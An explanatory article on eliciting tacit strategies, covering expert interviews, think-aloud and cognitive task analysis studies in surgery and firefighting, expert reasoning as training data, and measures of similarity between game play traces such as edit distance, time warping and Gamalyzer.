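# Eliciting tacit strategies from experts and learning systems

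## What is a tacit strategy, and why is it hard to state?

A tacit strategy is a consistent way of pursuing a goal that the actor follows but cannot fully state. Typists, doctors and chess players have such strategies. Programs that learn to play games also act on strategies that nobody wrote into them. Elicitation is any procedure that puts a tacit strategy into a form others can inspect, such as questioning an expert, comparing recorded games or examining the numbers inside a neural network.

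Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, said on the podcast Conversations with Tyler (2023) that as a young player he very often found the correct move, "but if you pin me as to why, I didn't really know". Magnus Carlsen, a later champion, said much the same in Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides*: "suddenly I make a move and I don't know why I did it".

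Remarks like these are only testimony, and a player may have reasons he has never looked for. *Implicit knowledge and motor skill* (Reed, McLeod and Dienes, 2010) reports a proper test, using a skill that psychologists already understood fairly well, catching a ball that comes straight towards the catcher. Earlier studies had shown that catchers run so that their angle of gaze above the horizontal keeps rising, but more and more slowly. If the angle starts to fall, the ball will land short, so the catcher has to come forward. If the rise speeds up, the ball is going overhead.

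Reed and colleagues asked 18 people who thought themselves better than average at ball games how they decided which way to move to catch a ball. Only one mentioned the angle of gaze, a physics student who reasoned it out on the spot and still got the rule wrong. The others credited "experience" or said they watched for the highest point of the flight, which a person facing the ball cannot detect. Another 24 people heard an explanation of the angle of gaze and then described how it would change during five kinds of throw. Their confidence hardly varied across the throws, but their accuracy ranged from 98 per cent down to 28 per cent and was lowest for the ball caught at eye level, which is the case that guides the run.

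In the last experiment, nine people caught balls while attending to their own gaze, then immediately chose which of seven descriptions matched how their gaze had moved. Film showed that the angle of gaze rose throughout for all nine. One person chose the right description, six said their gaze had risen and then held still, and two said it had dropped sharply at the end. The group was small, but the kind of error matters more than the count. These people gave false answers instead of keeping quiet, as a person who half knows something and lacks confidence would. The better ball players among them were more confident but no more accurate.

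### Polanyi and Collins

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the idea its usual statement in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) had already offered an explanation. A cyclist attends to staying upright and relies on many small muscular acts to do it, but is aware of those acts only through their result. Attending to the acts themselves spoils the performance, much as a word loses its meaning when someone repeats it twenty times and listens to the sound. Polanyi thought that people recognise faces and diagnose diseases in the same way, relying on visible features instead of muscular acts, so his account extends to skills of judgement such as chess.

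Polanyi granted that motion studies can identify some of the hidden muscular acts in a skill. He also argued that people could perform those acts before anyone had identified them, and that a learner who has the full list must still discover the knack of putting them together. Elicitation can therefore uncover parts of a skill, but a list of elicited rules is not enough to teach it to a pupil.

Polanyi's term covers very different cases, which the sociologist Harry Collins separates into relational, somatic and collective knowledge in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason", as Collins puts it in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. The expert is keeping a secret, or does not realise what the listener needs to hear. Somatic knowledge is what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle, which science can in principle describe even though the cyclist cannot.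 Collective knowledge comes only from living among the people who share it. Collins's example is a master baker. A machine can take over much of the baker's work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. Collins sees no present way to make collective knowledge explicit, though he does not rule one out.

Most crafts involve all three kinds, and they feel alike to a learner. Collins first studied the subject in scientists learning to build a new type of laser. Much of what they could learn only through personal contact later turned out to be relational. So when an expert doesn't explain something, we can't tell from that alone whether it is hard to put into words or nobody has yet asked the right question.

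### Three obstacles to saying it

Practice is the most familiar reason experts find it hard to state their strategies. On the textbook account, beginners think about each step, and their awareness of the steps fades as repetition makes them automatic. Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013) describes a test of this account with 100 typists. They averaged 72 words a minute at 94 per cent accuracy, yet in 80 seconds they could place only 15 letters correctly on a blank keyboard. The researchers then had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak layout, which puts the keys in different places. Once reasonably proficient, these typists could place 17 letters. The researchers concluded that typists never memorise the key positions, so there is no earlier conscious knowledge to fade. However, the typists were tested after they had learned the layout,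 and they may have known more on their first day. If the researchers are right, an interviewer who asks an expert to recall the rules they followed as a beginner may be asking for something that never existed.

A strategy can also be hard to state because it depends on too many details of the situation. Polanyi noted that any description of a friend's face also fits millions of other people, though we could tell our friend from any of them at a glance. The British police of his day built likenesses from a file of 550 facial features, but still used them only as one clue among others.

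A strategy that seems hard to state can turn out to be simple. Hatcheries employ people to separate male from female chicks on the day they hatch, at about 1,000 birds an hour and over 98 per cent accuracy. Sexers told Biederman and Shiffrar (*Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, 1987) that the work took years to perfect because there were so many types to learn; one had heard of more than 1,000 for each sex. Biederman and Shiffrar watched and interviewed a man who had sexed 55 million chicks, and asked him to circle the part that mattered on a set of photographs. In the area he circled, they found a pinhead-sized bump that bulges in males and is flat or pointed in females.

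A one-minute instruction sheet with this rule raised novices' scores on 18 photographs from 60.5 per cent correct to 84 per cent. Five professionals scored 72 per cent on the same set. The novices had not become better sexers than the professionals, since the set over-represented rare and difficult types, and a professional with a live chick can squeeze the bump to see its shape. A more telling result is that the novices' picture-by-picture scores correlated only 0.21 with the professionals' before instruction and 0.82 afterwards. The rule seems to have captured much of what the professionals were using, so in Collins's terms a good part of their knowledge was relational.

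Sometimes experts lack words for the cues they use. Bird-watchers can name a species from a glimpse too brief to show any single feature, and they call its overall look its "jizz", a word that doesn't identify the features that make up that look. Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, argues that such judgements depend on particular cues even when they feel like a single impression. Readers, for instance, believe that they take in words whole, but when asked whether "rows" is a flower they often answer yes, which suggests that they are converting letters to sounds. Horsey also describes a crowd of bird-watchers who could not identify a wader with an unfamiliar jizz. It was a very common species that had lost its tail, so the tail had evidently been part of the impression, though nobody had singled it out.

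### The same obstacles in a trained network

Many game-playing programs learn by reinforcement learning. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over the long run. In chess the reward might be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody labels the right moves, so the program has to learn which of its moves led to the result. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, so the program can improve without training on human games.

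A learning system usually stores what it learns in a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed when the network is used. For each chess position, every unit produces a number called its activation, which changes with the position. In many chess networks, the last layer gives a probability for every legal move.

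Such a network never starts with spoken rules that it later forgets, so automatic practice applies to it only in the form that the typing study suggests. The excess of detail applies in full, because a single move can depend on every piece on the board through millions of weights. The lack of shared words is most severe after self-play, because a program that never had to explain a plan to a partner had no pressure to divide up the game as human players do.

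Some writers would object to calling a tacit strategy knowledge. Collins denies that machines have knowledge, because they do not share our social life and intentions. The psychologists Shanks and St. John, to whom Reed and colleagues reply, argued that rules stored in connection weights are not implicit knowledge even in people, because weights are not something anyone could report. Neither objection rules out a regular way of acting, which is all that a tacit strategy requires.

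Unlike a human expert, a chess network that outputs only moves and evaluations cannot answer questions, but researchers can run it millions of times, show it the same position with a single pawn shifted, record every activation, and change some activations to see whether the move changes. Shanks and St. John proposed two tests for studies of unreported knowledge: the investigator must have tried hard enough to draw the knowledge out, and that knowledge must be what controls the behaviour. Both tests are difficult to meet with people, whereas with networks access is seldom a problem and most of the difficulty is in showing that the knowledge found controls the behaviour.

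### The terms, in one chess game

In 2013 Anand beat Levon Aronian at the Tata Steel tournament. The **play trace** of that game is the recorded sequence of positions and moves. A fuller trace would also include thinking times, such as the 25 minutes Anand spent before playing his bishop to c5 on move 15.

A **policy** is the rule, explicit or not, that gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. Here s is the position before the bishop move and a is any legal move. Anand's policy may have given the bishop move a probability near 1 or only 1/2, and we can't tell which from one game. With a network, researchers can read the probability directly. The probability that a policy produces all of one player's moves in a given trace is the product π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …, so small differences between two policies compound over many moves.

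A **strategy** is a description of a policy, or of part of one, that ties the actions to a goal. Several strategies can fit the same policy. Anand, for example, said he found the bishop move by elimination. He also said he had prepared the line for an earlier match, had forgotten it, and then had a sudden picture of a knight on d3 that he needed to make sense of. As the attack developed, he recognised a famous old game, Rotlewi against Rubinstein, in which the bishops point at the enemy king in the same way. A reader with only the moves could write "rule out the alternatives" or "aim the bishops as Rubinstein did", and either would fit. The two strategies would lead to different moves in other positions, especially where the familiar pattern is a trap.

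Ball catching shows how a more detailed record of behavior can decide between two descriptions. *Embodied Heuristics* contrasts the gaze rule with an older view that a player behaves "as if he had solved a set of differential equations" and so predicts the ball's path. Both get the fielder to the right place, but a fielder who could predict the landing point could run there and wait, whereas one who follows the gaze rule arrives with the ball. According to Reed and colleagues, films show fielders arriving with the ball. Fielders sometimes wait when they have also had to run sideways, which the gaze theory can accommodate.

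**Skill** is how well a player performs, measured independently of how the player plays. Chess uses the Elo rating. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 0.76. After each game a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score. The moves themselves do not enter into it.

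**Style** is how players of equal strength still differ. When Carlsen defended his title against Fabiano Caruana in 2018, their ratings were 2835 and 2832, which gives Carlsen an expected score of 0.504 per game, and they drew all twelve classical games. Carlsen has said that he looks at short lines and evaluates them well, while Caruana calculates very long lines. Anand agreed and added that Caruana is better at finding the exceptions that a player guided by feel will miss, though he thought the difference was small. These are players' impressions, not measurements. Players who are equal at one task may also be unequal at another, as when Carlsen won the match's rapid tie-break 3–0.

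An **embedding** is a list of numbers assigned to a trace, a player or a policy so that similar ones lie close together. A crude embedding of Anand's game might consist of the share of his moves that were captures, the move number when the queens were traded and his average thinking time. Two games with nearly the same three numbers would count as similar, even if one was a brilliant attack and the other a blunder. In most modern embeddings, a network learns the numbers during training and none of them has a name, which makes it harder to find out how nearby items are alike.

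### Three sources of evidence

The actor's own account is the easiest evidence to collect and often the only kind that mentions goals. It can be incomplete, as when surgeons describing an operation leave out steps they perform, or wrong, as with the catchers who believed they watched for the top of the flight.

An observer with a record of what an actor does may see a regularity in it that the actor would not mention. Over a long career, Anand noticed that Garry Kasparov tended to lash out in positions where his pieces had little to do, and that Vladimir Kramnik knew how to steer Kasparov into such positions. An opponent can use this regularity whether or not Kasparov could have stated it, but it does not by itself show what he was aiming at.

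Researchers can observe little of what happens inside a person during play, but they can record everything that happens inside a network. They have used such recordings to look for chess ideas in AlphaZero, a program that learned by self-play. A network can contain a pattern that matches a human idea but has no effect on its moves, so researchers also need to alter the pattern and see whether the network plays differently.

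## How much of what they do can experts put into words?

Surgeons who talk through an operation as they teach it leave out about half of the steps and well over half of the decisions. Follow-up questions recover some of what was left out, but the answers can include reasons that played no part in the decision. How far to trust an expert's account depends on what they are asked and when.

### Thinking aloud

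The simplest method is to have people say what they are thinking while they work, which produces a transcript called a think-aloud protocol. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon set out the theory behind this method in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report what they are paying attention to at the time, and that much of what they say beyond that is inference.

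Someone multiplying 24 by 36 aloud might say "six times 24 is 144, thirty times 24 is 720, so 864". The person attended to those numbers but not to the process that produced "six fours are 24", so they would leave that process out of an honest report of their thinking.

Ericsson and Simon thought that people could say aloud thoughts already in words without changing how they think. Describing a mental picture, such as an imagined chess position, takes longer but shouldn't change their thinking either. Explaining might, because the speaker has to look for information that the task didn't call for. An experimenter who follows their method gives the speaker a practice problem, asks for whatever comes to mind, and says only "keep talking" if the speaker goes quiet, without asking for explanations such as "Why did you do that?"

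Van de Wiel (2017), in *Examining expertise using interviews and verbal protocols*, makes a similar distinction for studies of experts. Ordinary interviews are a good way to explore a field, but what experts report during a task, or immediately after it, reflects their thinking more closely.

### Do people invent their reasons?

The best-known case against asking for reasons is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson also found that people who had only heard about an experiment tended to name the same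 causes as people who had taken part. They concluded that people often explain their own choices as an outsider would, using common ideas about why people make choices.

Ericsson and Simon replied that such experiments ask for information the participants never had in mind. A shopper can't notice the effect of position, which appears only when someone compares many shoppers. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people can often report what they were attending to, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. On either view, it is safer to ask "What did you notice?" than "Why did you choose that?"

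Even the safer question can fail, as it did with the ball catchers who misdescribed their own gaze moments after attending to it.

Talking might also change the thinking it is supposed to reveal. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who spoke during a task with people who worked in silence. Thinking aloud made no detectable difference to how well people did (the correlation was −0.03), though it tended to slow them down. Describing or explaining their thoughts made people do better, which means they were no longer doing the task in their usual way. The analysis doesn't show how much of their thinking people report, since a chess player could play as well while thinking aloud as in silence and still never say why a move came to mind.

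### Going back over one incident

A fire commander can't stop to narrate in the middle of a fire. The Critical Decision Method instead takes the expert back over one past incident several times. Klein and MacGregor (1988), in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, describe how it works:

1. The interviewer and the expert choose an incident, usually from the past three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed.
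2. The expert tells the whole story, and the interviewer tries not to interrupt.
3. Together they build a timeline of what happened and what the expert could see or knew at each point. Often the expert also draws a map.
4. The interviewer goes through the timeline and asks where the expert's understanding of the situation changed, and which cues changed it.
5. The interviewer then turns to the decision points, where someone could have acted differently, even if the expert never considered it. Useful questions here are whether the case resembled an earlier one, what information was missing, and what would have happened if the expert had done nothing.

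Interviewers spend up to two hours on a single incident, according to *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods* (Militello, 2026). Their questions bring out details that a log of a commander's orders would not contain. One commander moved a crowd back because he remembered a billboard that had crashed into the street when fire burned through its supports. Another firefighter pictured several times how to support an unconscious car-crash victim before starting the rescue. Commanders also judged the heat of a fire from the colour of its smoke.

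Klein and colleagues developed the recognition-primed decision model from such interviews. In this model, an expert recognises a situation as typical, thinks first of the typical response, and looks for another only if that one seems unworkable. The expert never compares a list of options. However, the interview method and the model came from the same studies, and the interviewers' questions about cues and goals follow the model. Answers that fit the model therefore support it less than they would if the questions had been developed independently. Klein and MacGregor also call their analysis of decision points "largely inferential".

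There is some evidence that the accounts are stable. Militello cites a study in which people reported their incidents the same way three and five months after the first interview. But these are vivid events that the experts have often thought about and discussed since, and a well-rehearsed story stays the same whether or not it is accurate.

### What surgeons leave out

The Critical Decision Method is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what thinking a task requires. Surgical educators use another form to try to list every step and decision in an operation. They call this list a "gold standard".

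Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011), in *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, combined six trauma surgeons' accounts of the cricothyrotomy, in which a surgeon cuts an opening in the front of the neck so that a patient can breathe. Each surgeon separately answered questions about when to operate, what equipment to use, what to do, and what to decide under different conditions. The researchers wrote up each interview and sent it to the surgeon to review. They then merged the six write-ups and sent the result to all six surgeons.

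Researchers can use a list like this to count what an expert leaves out. In *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008) filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. They told the surgeons, all known as outstanding teachers, to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The lead researcher then questioned each surgeon closely about the film. From these interviews, the researchers made a list of 26 steps and a list of decisions, and compared both with what each surgeon had said while teaching.

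| Share of the list that each surgeon stated | Surgeon A | Surgeon B | Surgeon C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps: what to do | 61% | 46% | 50% |
| Steps: how to do it | 50% | 30% | 26% |
| Decisions | 43% | 25% | 38% |

The surgeons explained how to do about 13, 8 and 7 of the 26 steps, respectively. The decisions on the list include how hard a surgeon can push without causing harm and whether the patient is tolerating the procedure. The paper gives the number of decisions as 14 in some places and 16 in others, but the percentages fit 16 better.

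Sullivan and colleagues conclude that experts have "literally lost access" to the steps they leave out, but their results suggest something milder. The list of steps came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so at least one of them could state each item with help. Some items are not tacit at all. The list begins with obtaining the patient's consent and checking that the equipment works, and a surgeon who skips these while teaching has surely not forgotten them. The study measures what surgeons fail to volunteer, which is important for teaching, but it doesn't show what they are unable to say.

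*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) comes closer to answering that question because it also measured how much prompting adds. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, interviewed them, and interviewed three more surgeons to help establish a list of 46 steps. While teaching, the experts left out an average of 71 per cent of the clinical knowledge, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. They explained how to do an action only 13 per cent of the time. In the interviews, they described 44 per cent of the list when recalling the procedure unprompted and 66 per cent when asked specific questions. Prompting added about 11 steps, but the average expert still left out a third of the list.

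Clark and colleagues (2012) compared three ways of capturing surgeons' descriptions of a complex task. According to Morozova, Martindale and Currie (2017), in *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation*, surgeons who recalled the procedure freely left out almost 70 per cent of what a novice would need. Interviews based on cognitive task analysis captured more of both the actions and the decisions. The results agree well, but much of this work comes from one group at the University of Southern California, whose members use the same method to make the lists.

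A list could be incomplete and still help learners. Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and junior surgeons either to the usual cricothyrotomy lesson or to one based on their gold-standard list. Surgeons who didn't know which lesson each learner had taken then scored them as they operated on a model. Those taught from the list scored 17.75 out of 19, against 15.14 for the others. But the scoring checklist came from the same list, and one of the surgeons who had helped to make that list taught the higher-scoring group. The two groups did not differ significantly on a test of knowledge. Learners who took the usual lesson also scored about 80 per cent, so they must pick up much of what is on the list from ordinary explanation, demonstration and practice.

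Clark estimates in *Cognitive task analysis for expert-based instruction in healthcare* that teaching based on cognitive task analysis improves learning by an average of 45 per cent over teaching based on current methods of task analysis. Clark helped to develop the surgical interviews, so an estimate from an outside group would be useful.

### What the gold standard misses

These omission rates all depend on the list of steps used for scoring. Sullivan and colleagues found no established list for colonoscopy, so they relied on surgeons at their own hospital and a single analyst. If no surgeon mentions a step in any interview, it isn't on the list, and leaving it out doesn't count as an omission. The true omission rates may therefore be higher than the published ones.

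A list can also contain things that experts believe they do but don't. If researchers had asked skilled ball catchers for a gold standard, it would probably have included "watch for the highest point of the flight", and every catcher would have approved that step on review. Sullivan and colleagues used film of their surgeons at work to prompt the interviews and to score what the surgeons said, but they don't report checking whether the surgeons performed each step as described.

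Three experts is a small but common sample size. Sullivan and colleagues chose three because work in other fields suggested that two to five experts were enough, but they acknowledged that nobody knew whether this held for surgery. Morozova and colleagues interviewed four transplant surgeons and found no contradictions among them. All four worked at the same Edinburgh hospital, and the researchers suggest that local habits may explain the agreement.

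*Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation* (2023) reports a larger study, which found more variety. Across 64 interviews, anaesthesiologists who had handled simulated emergencies differed in how they interpreted and managed the same case. Three or four experts may be enough to find the steps that everyone shares, but they are too few to show the range of strategies in a profession. Merging their accounts into one list also hides any differences between them, so a researcher who wants to study style would need to keep the accounts apart.

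### Experts' reasoning as training data

Companies that build language models now want experts' reasoning too. They train models on chains of thought, which are reasoning written out step by step. Experts who write these alone tend to skip steps that seem obvious to them. Zou and Xu (2026) propose in *BC Protocol* that the expert talk to a carefully chosen partner instead.

The partner should know the field well enough to follow the expert but not well enough to fill in the steps the expert skips. When the expert skips a step, the partner asks about it. Sometimes the partner asks what would follow if an unstated assumption were false, which is close to the "what if" questions of the Critical Decision Method. The partner decides when to stop, because an expert would stop as soon as the judgement felt obvious. The written samples made from the recording omit the small talk and most of the questions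 but keep the expert's hesitations and changes of mind.

Zou and Xu tested the method on themselves, with Xu as the expert and Zou as the partner. The subject was judgements about fiction, mainly detective and mystery stories. They produced 20 samples from their conversations, and Xu wrote another 20 alone on the same topics. Three language models scored all 40 from 1 to 5 on five qualities, without being told where each sample came from.

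| Average score | Dialogue | Written alone |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness of the reasoning | 4.80 | 1.30 |
| Completeness of the reasoning | 2.91 | 2.63 |
| Hidden premises made explicit | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| Density of information | 3.02 | 4.07 |
| Assumptions tested by "what if" | 1.50 | 1.20 |

Only the differences in naturalness and density were statistically significant. The scoring rules defined naturalness as visible trial and error, hesitation and self-correction, so transcripts that deliberately keep these features were bound to score higher on it than polished prose. Xu also recorded no samples of speech without a partner, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having a partner from the effect of talking instead of writing.

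Of the five scores, the one for hidden premises comes closest to measuring tacit knowledge, and the two sets were level on it. Zou and Xu suggest that the scoring instructions may not have been sensitive enough, or that Xu is unusually explicit when writing alone. Either could be true, but the experiment gives no good evidence that the conversations brought out more of what Xu normally leaves unsaid.

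Zou and Xu left training a model on the samples to a companion paper. They used no human judges, tried no other pair or subject, and didn't check whether the reasoning in the samples had led Xu to each judgement. They acknowledge that if the partner asks too many questions, the expert starts to produce "rationalization noise", or justifications made up after the fact. Their only safeguard is the partner's sense of when this has begun. A company may not mind invented reasons if a model trained on them gives good answers, but they are worse than no reasons for anyone who wants to know how the expert decides.

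### When to ask and when to watch

Interviews work best for eliciting goals and cues. *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (Hoffman, 2005) describes a weather forecaster who predicted when fog would lift by looking towards the city centre and counting how many floors of a building she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at ten in the morning, no pilot would take off until after lunch. No official manual would contain this rule, and a file of her forecasts would show how often she was right but not that she used the building.

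Interviews are also useful for rare cases. A fire commander may face a collapsing billboard only once in a career, too rarely for anyone to find a pattern in the records, but one good interview can recover what the commander learned. Militello describes interviews with nurses that revealed skills missing from the training materials. A separate group of nurses judged the findings accurate, so the skills are less likely to be one person's invention.

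Asking experts how they prevent problems is harder than asking how they fix them. The transplant surgeons whom Morozova and colleagues interviewed sometimes struggled to think of an example because they didn't remember cases in which their skill had avoided a complication. An interviewer who asks for memorable incidents will hear much more about fixing problems than about preventing them. A complete record of ordinary cases would include both.

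Experts are also bad at reporting how often they do something, small differences in timing, and influences they never noticed, such as the position of a pair of stockings. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) includes among its methods specially designed tasks that reveal an expert's reasoning without necessarily asking about it. Researchers can also start from the expert's past decisions, and some now have language models draft a description of the strategy behind them. This requires a record of many decisions and the situations in which the expert made them. Hospitals seldom have such a record for an operation, whereas a chess website stores every move of every game.

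## How do you measure whether two games were played the same way?

Before researchers can find a strategy in recorded games, they must decide what makes two games alike. Loh and Sheng (2013) picked out likely experts in a training game by comparing players' courses of action as if they were strings of letters. In *Novelty Search for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Network Weights*, Jackson and Daley (2019) judged how new a program's behaviour was by how far its sequence of actions differed from others. Both results depend on how similarity is defined, as does every map, cluster or embedding of play traces.

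Suppose players of a simple game can gather resources (G), build (B) or attack (A). One player gathers twice, builds, then attacks, leaving the trace GGBA. A second attacks first, then builds and gathers twice (ABGG). A third plays like the first but builds twice (GGBBA). Whether ABGG or GGBBA is closer to GGBA depends on the measure.

### Counting actions

The simplest measure counts how often each action occurs and adds up the differences. GGBA and ABGG both contain two Gs, one B and one A, so the distance between them is 0. GGBBA has one more B, so its distance from GGBA is 1. Counting ignores order, so it treats an early raid and a prepared attack as the same strategy.

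Counting pairs of neighbouring actions keeps some of the order. GGBA contains GG, GB and BA, while ABGG contains AB, BG and GG, so their counts differ by 4. GGBBA still differs from GGBA by only 1, because it adds the pair BB.

Researchers often add features they choose by hand, such as the length of the game or the final score. Nguyen, Perez-Liebana and Lucas (2025), in *JSON-Bag*, tried to avoid this. Their program writes out every game state as a list of items, such as "this player has 2 wood", and counts how often each item appears over the whole game. The counts keep a little information about timing, because a card that a player holds from the start appears in more states than one drawn late.

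However, JSON-Bag treats each number as a separate label, so turn 8 is no closer to turn 12 than to an unrelated label such as "wood". In one test, the task was to identify which of five programs had played a game of Dots and Boxes, a pencil-and-paper game. The number of turns alone was enough to get this right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for JSON-Bag, which had the same information and much more.

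### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of changes that turn one sequence into another, where a change inserts, deletes or replaces one action. Let D(i, j) be the distance between the first i actions of one trace and the first j actions of the other. Turning a sequence into nothing means deleting all of it, so D(i, 0) = i and D(0, j) = j. Otherwise

D(i, j) = min{ D(i−1, j) + 1, D(i, j−1) + 1, D(i−1, j−1) + c },

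where c is 0 if the two latest actions are the same and 1 if they differ. The three options are to delete, to insert, and to match or replace. For GGBA and ABGG, the rule fills in this table from the top left:

| | – | A | B | G | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| G | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| G | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| A | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The bottom right corner shows that the edit distance between GGBA and ABGG is 4. GGBA becomes GGBBA with one insertion, so the distance between them is 1. The closest trace to GGBA is therefore GGBBA by edit distance, whereas it was ABGG by counts. An analyst who groups each game with its nearest neighbour would report a different "shared strategy" under each measure.

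Edit distance doesn't account for the situation in which a player acted. It also weights all replacements equally, so replacing an archer attack with a cavalry attack adds as much to the distance as replacing it with a surrender. Moving a single action adds 2, one for the deletion and one for the insertion, whether it moves by two places or two hundred.

### Dynamic time warping

Two players may go through the same stages at different speeds. Dynamic time warping allows for this by letting one moment in a game match several successive moments in another. It usually compares game states instead of actions, and it needs a distance d between any two states. Its recurrence, which *Glyph* (2021) applies to puzzle games, looks much like the one for edit distance:

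D(i, j) = d(sᵢ, qⱼ) + min{ D(i−1, j), D(i, j−1), D(i−1, j−1) }.

Here sᵢ and qⱼ are the latest states in the two games, D(0, 0) is 0, and every other entry in the top row and left column is infinite. If the letters of the toy game are states, and d is 0 for equal letters and 1 for different ones, both Bs in GGBBA can match the single B in GGBA without adding to the distance.

| Distance from GGBA | ABGG | GGBBA |
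|---|---|---|
| Action counts | 0 | 1 |
| Edit distance | 4 | 1 |
| Dynamic time warping | 4 | 0 |

Time warping thus ignores how long each stage lasts, which is a mistake if the extra building was the purpose of the plan. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends such methods when the timing of decisions is part of a player's style, but the analyst would then have to include timing in the description of each state, or the warping would remove much of it.

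Choosing d can be a research problem. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SAT-RTS*, compared small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the record gives the position and health of every unit but doesn't reliably show which unit in one state corresponds to which in another. They paired up the units so that the total distance between partners was as small as possible, and used that total as d. If one state had fewer units, they added imaginary ones extremely far away. This assumes that losing a unit changes a battle more than any movement of units does.

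### Gamalyzer and the designer's opinion

Joseph Osborn and Michael Mateas designed Gamalyzer to compare play traces from any game. It is an edit distance in which replacing an action with a similar one adds little to the total. Osborn (2013) explains how it scores replacements. Each action has a type and a list of details. Two different words in the details are 1 apart, while the distance between two numbers depends on the gap between them. Gamalyzer averages these differences or gives more weight to details that come earlier in the list. It can't match actions of different types, so it deletes one and inserts the other. It also can't match actions too far apart in time, a limit that the user sets with a "warp window".

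*Evaluating Play Trace (Dis)similarity Metrics* (Osborn, Samuel and colleagues, 2014) tested Gamalyzer on Prom Week, a game about high-school students in the week before a dance. In a typical move, the player has Chloe flirt with Doug. The researchers described such moves in two ways. The first gave every move the same type. The second used the move's social intention as its type, in this case increasing romance, and treated Chloe, flirting and Doug as equally important details. Under the second, having Chloe flirt with somebody else is a small change, but having her make friends with Doug is a completely different kind of move.

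They expected Gamalyzer to agree with a designer's judgement better than event counts would, because counts lose the order of events. They also expected it to beat comparisons of game states, because the right features of a state are hard to choose and different sequences of moves can lead to the same state.

One of the game's designers rated traces drawn from 3,186 complete plays of one story. In each of 25 trials, the designer rated from 1 to 7 how much the player's strategy in each of five traces differed from that in a sixth. In two further tests, the designer rated how atypical each trace was within a set of ten, and how varied a whole set was. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of each measure after rescaling the ratings from 0 to 1.

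| Measure | Difference between traces | Untypical traces | Variety of a set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamalyzer, typed by intention | 0.208 | 0.279 | 0.189 |
| Counts of intention, actor and target | 0.219 | 0.292 | 0.173 |
| Counts of action names | 0.236 | 0.304 | 0.242 |
| Gamalyzer, one type for all moves | 0.287 | 0.326 | 0.290 |
| Final game state | 0.592 | 0.557 | 0.576 |

Comparing final states did very badly. By comparison, a rule that always answered "halfway" could never have an error above 0.5. The poor result supports the second hypothesis, although the researchers didn't compare intermediate states.

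The evidence for the first hypothesis is weak. Gamalyzer beat both kinds of count only when the researchers described the moves in the right way, and even then its lead was much smaller than one step on the designer's scale. The settings that worked best also suggest that order mattered little. Gamalyzer had its lowest error with the widest warp window available, and the action names had theirs when the researchers counted single actions instead of pairs or longer runs. The researchers concluded that what a player did mattered much more than when, which surprised the designer. The ratings were one person's view of one short story, and because the researchers chose the settings that gave the lowest error on those ratings, the errors would probably be higher on others.

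### Routes through a level

For games of movement, a trace can be a path through space. Campbell, Tremblay and Verbrugge (2015), in *Clustering Player Paths*, compared three measures of the distance between paths:

- The Hausdorff distance takes each point on one path, finds the nearest point on the other, and reports the largest gap it meets in either direction. Like a count, it ignores order.
- The Fréchet distance is the shortest leash that would let a man walk one path while his dog walks the other, if each can change speed but neither can turn back. It allows for differences in pace, as time warping does, but reports the worst gap instead of a total.
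- The area between the paths is easy to picture, but it isn't always well defined when a path doubles back.

The researchers tested the measures on a level with four corridors from start to finish, so they knew which paths belonged together. A search program generated 1,500 paths. K-Means++ clustering then sorted them into four groups, 31 times for each measure, and the researchers checked how much the groups overlapped in the middle of the level. The area measure gave the most consistent results but took the longest to compute. The Fréchet measure put about one to three paths in the wrong group on average, and the Hausdorff measure performed worst.

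The ranking was less clear on another level, which had a guard instead of corridors. As the guard turned, the same gap opened four times. Area was still best, but Hausdorff did about as well as Fréchet.

The clustering method mattered too. DBSCAN, which groups paths that lie close together and leaves out the rest, gave similar results with all three measures. With Fréchet, it produced no overlap in the middle of the corridor level but left 156 of the 1,500 paths ungrouped. A designer might be happy to ignore those paths, but someone looking for an unusual strategy should probably start with them.

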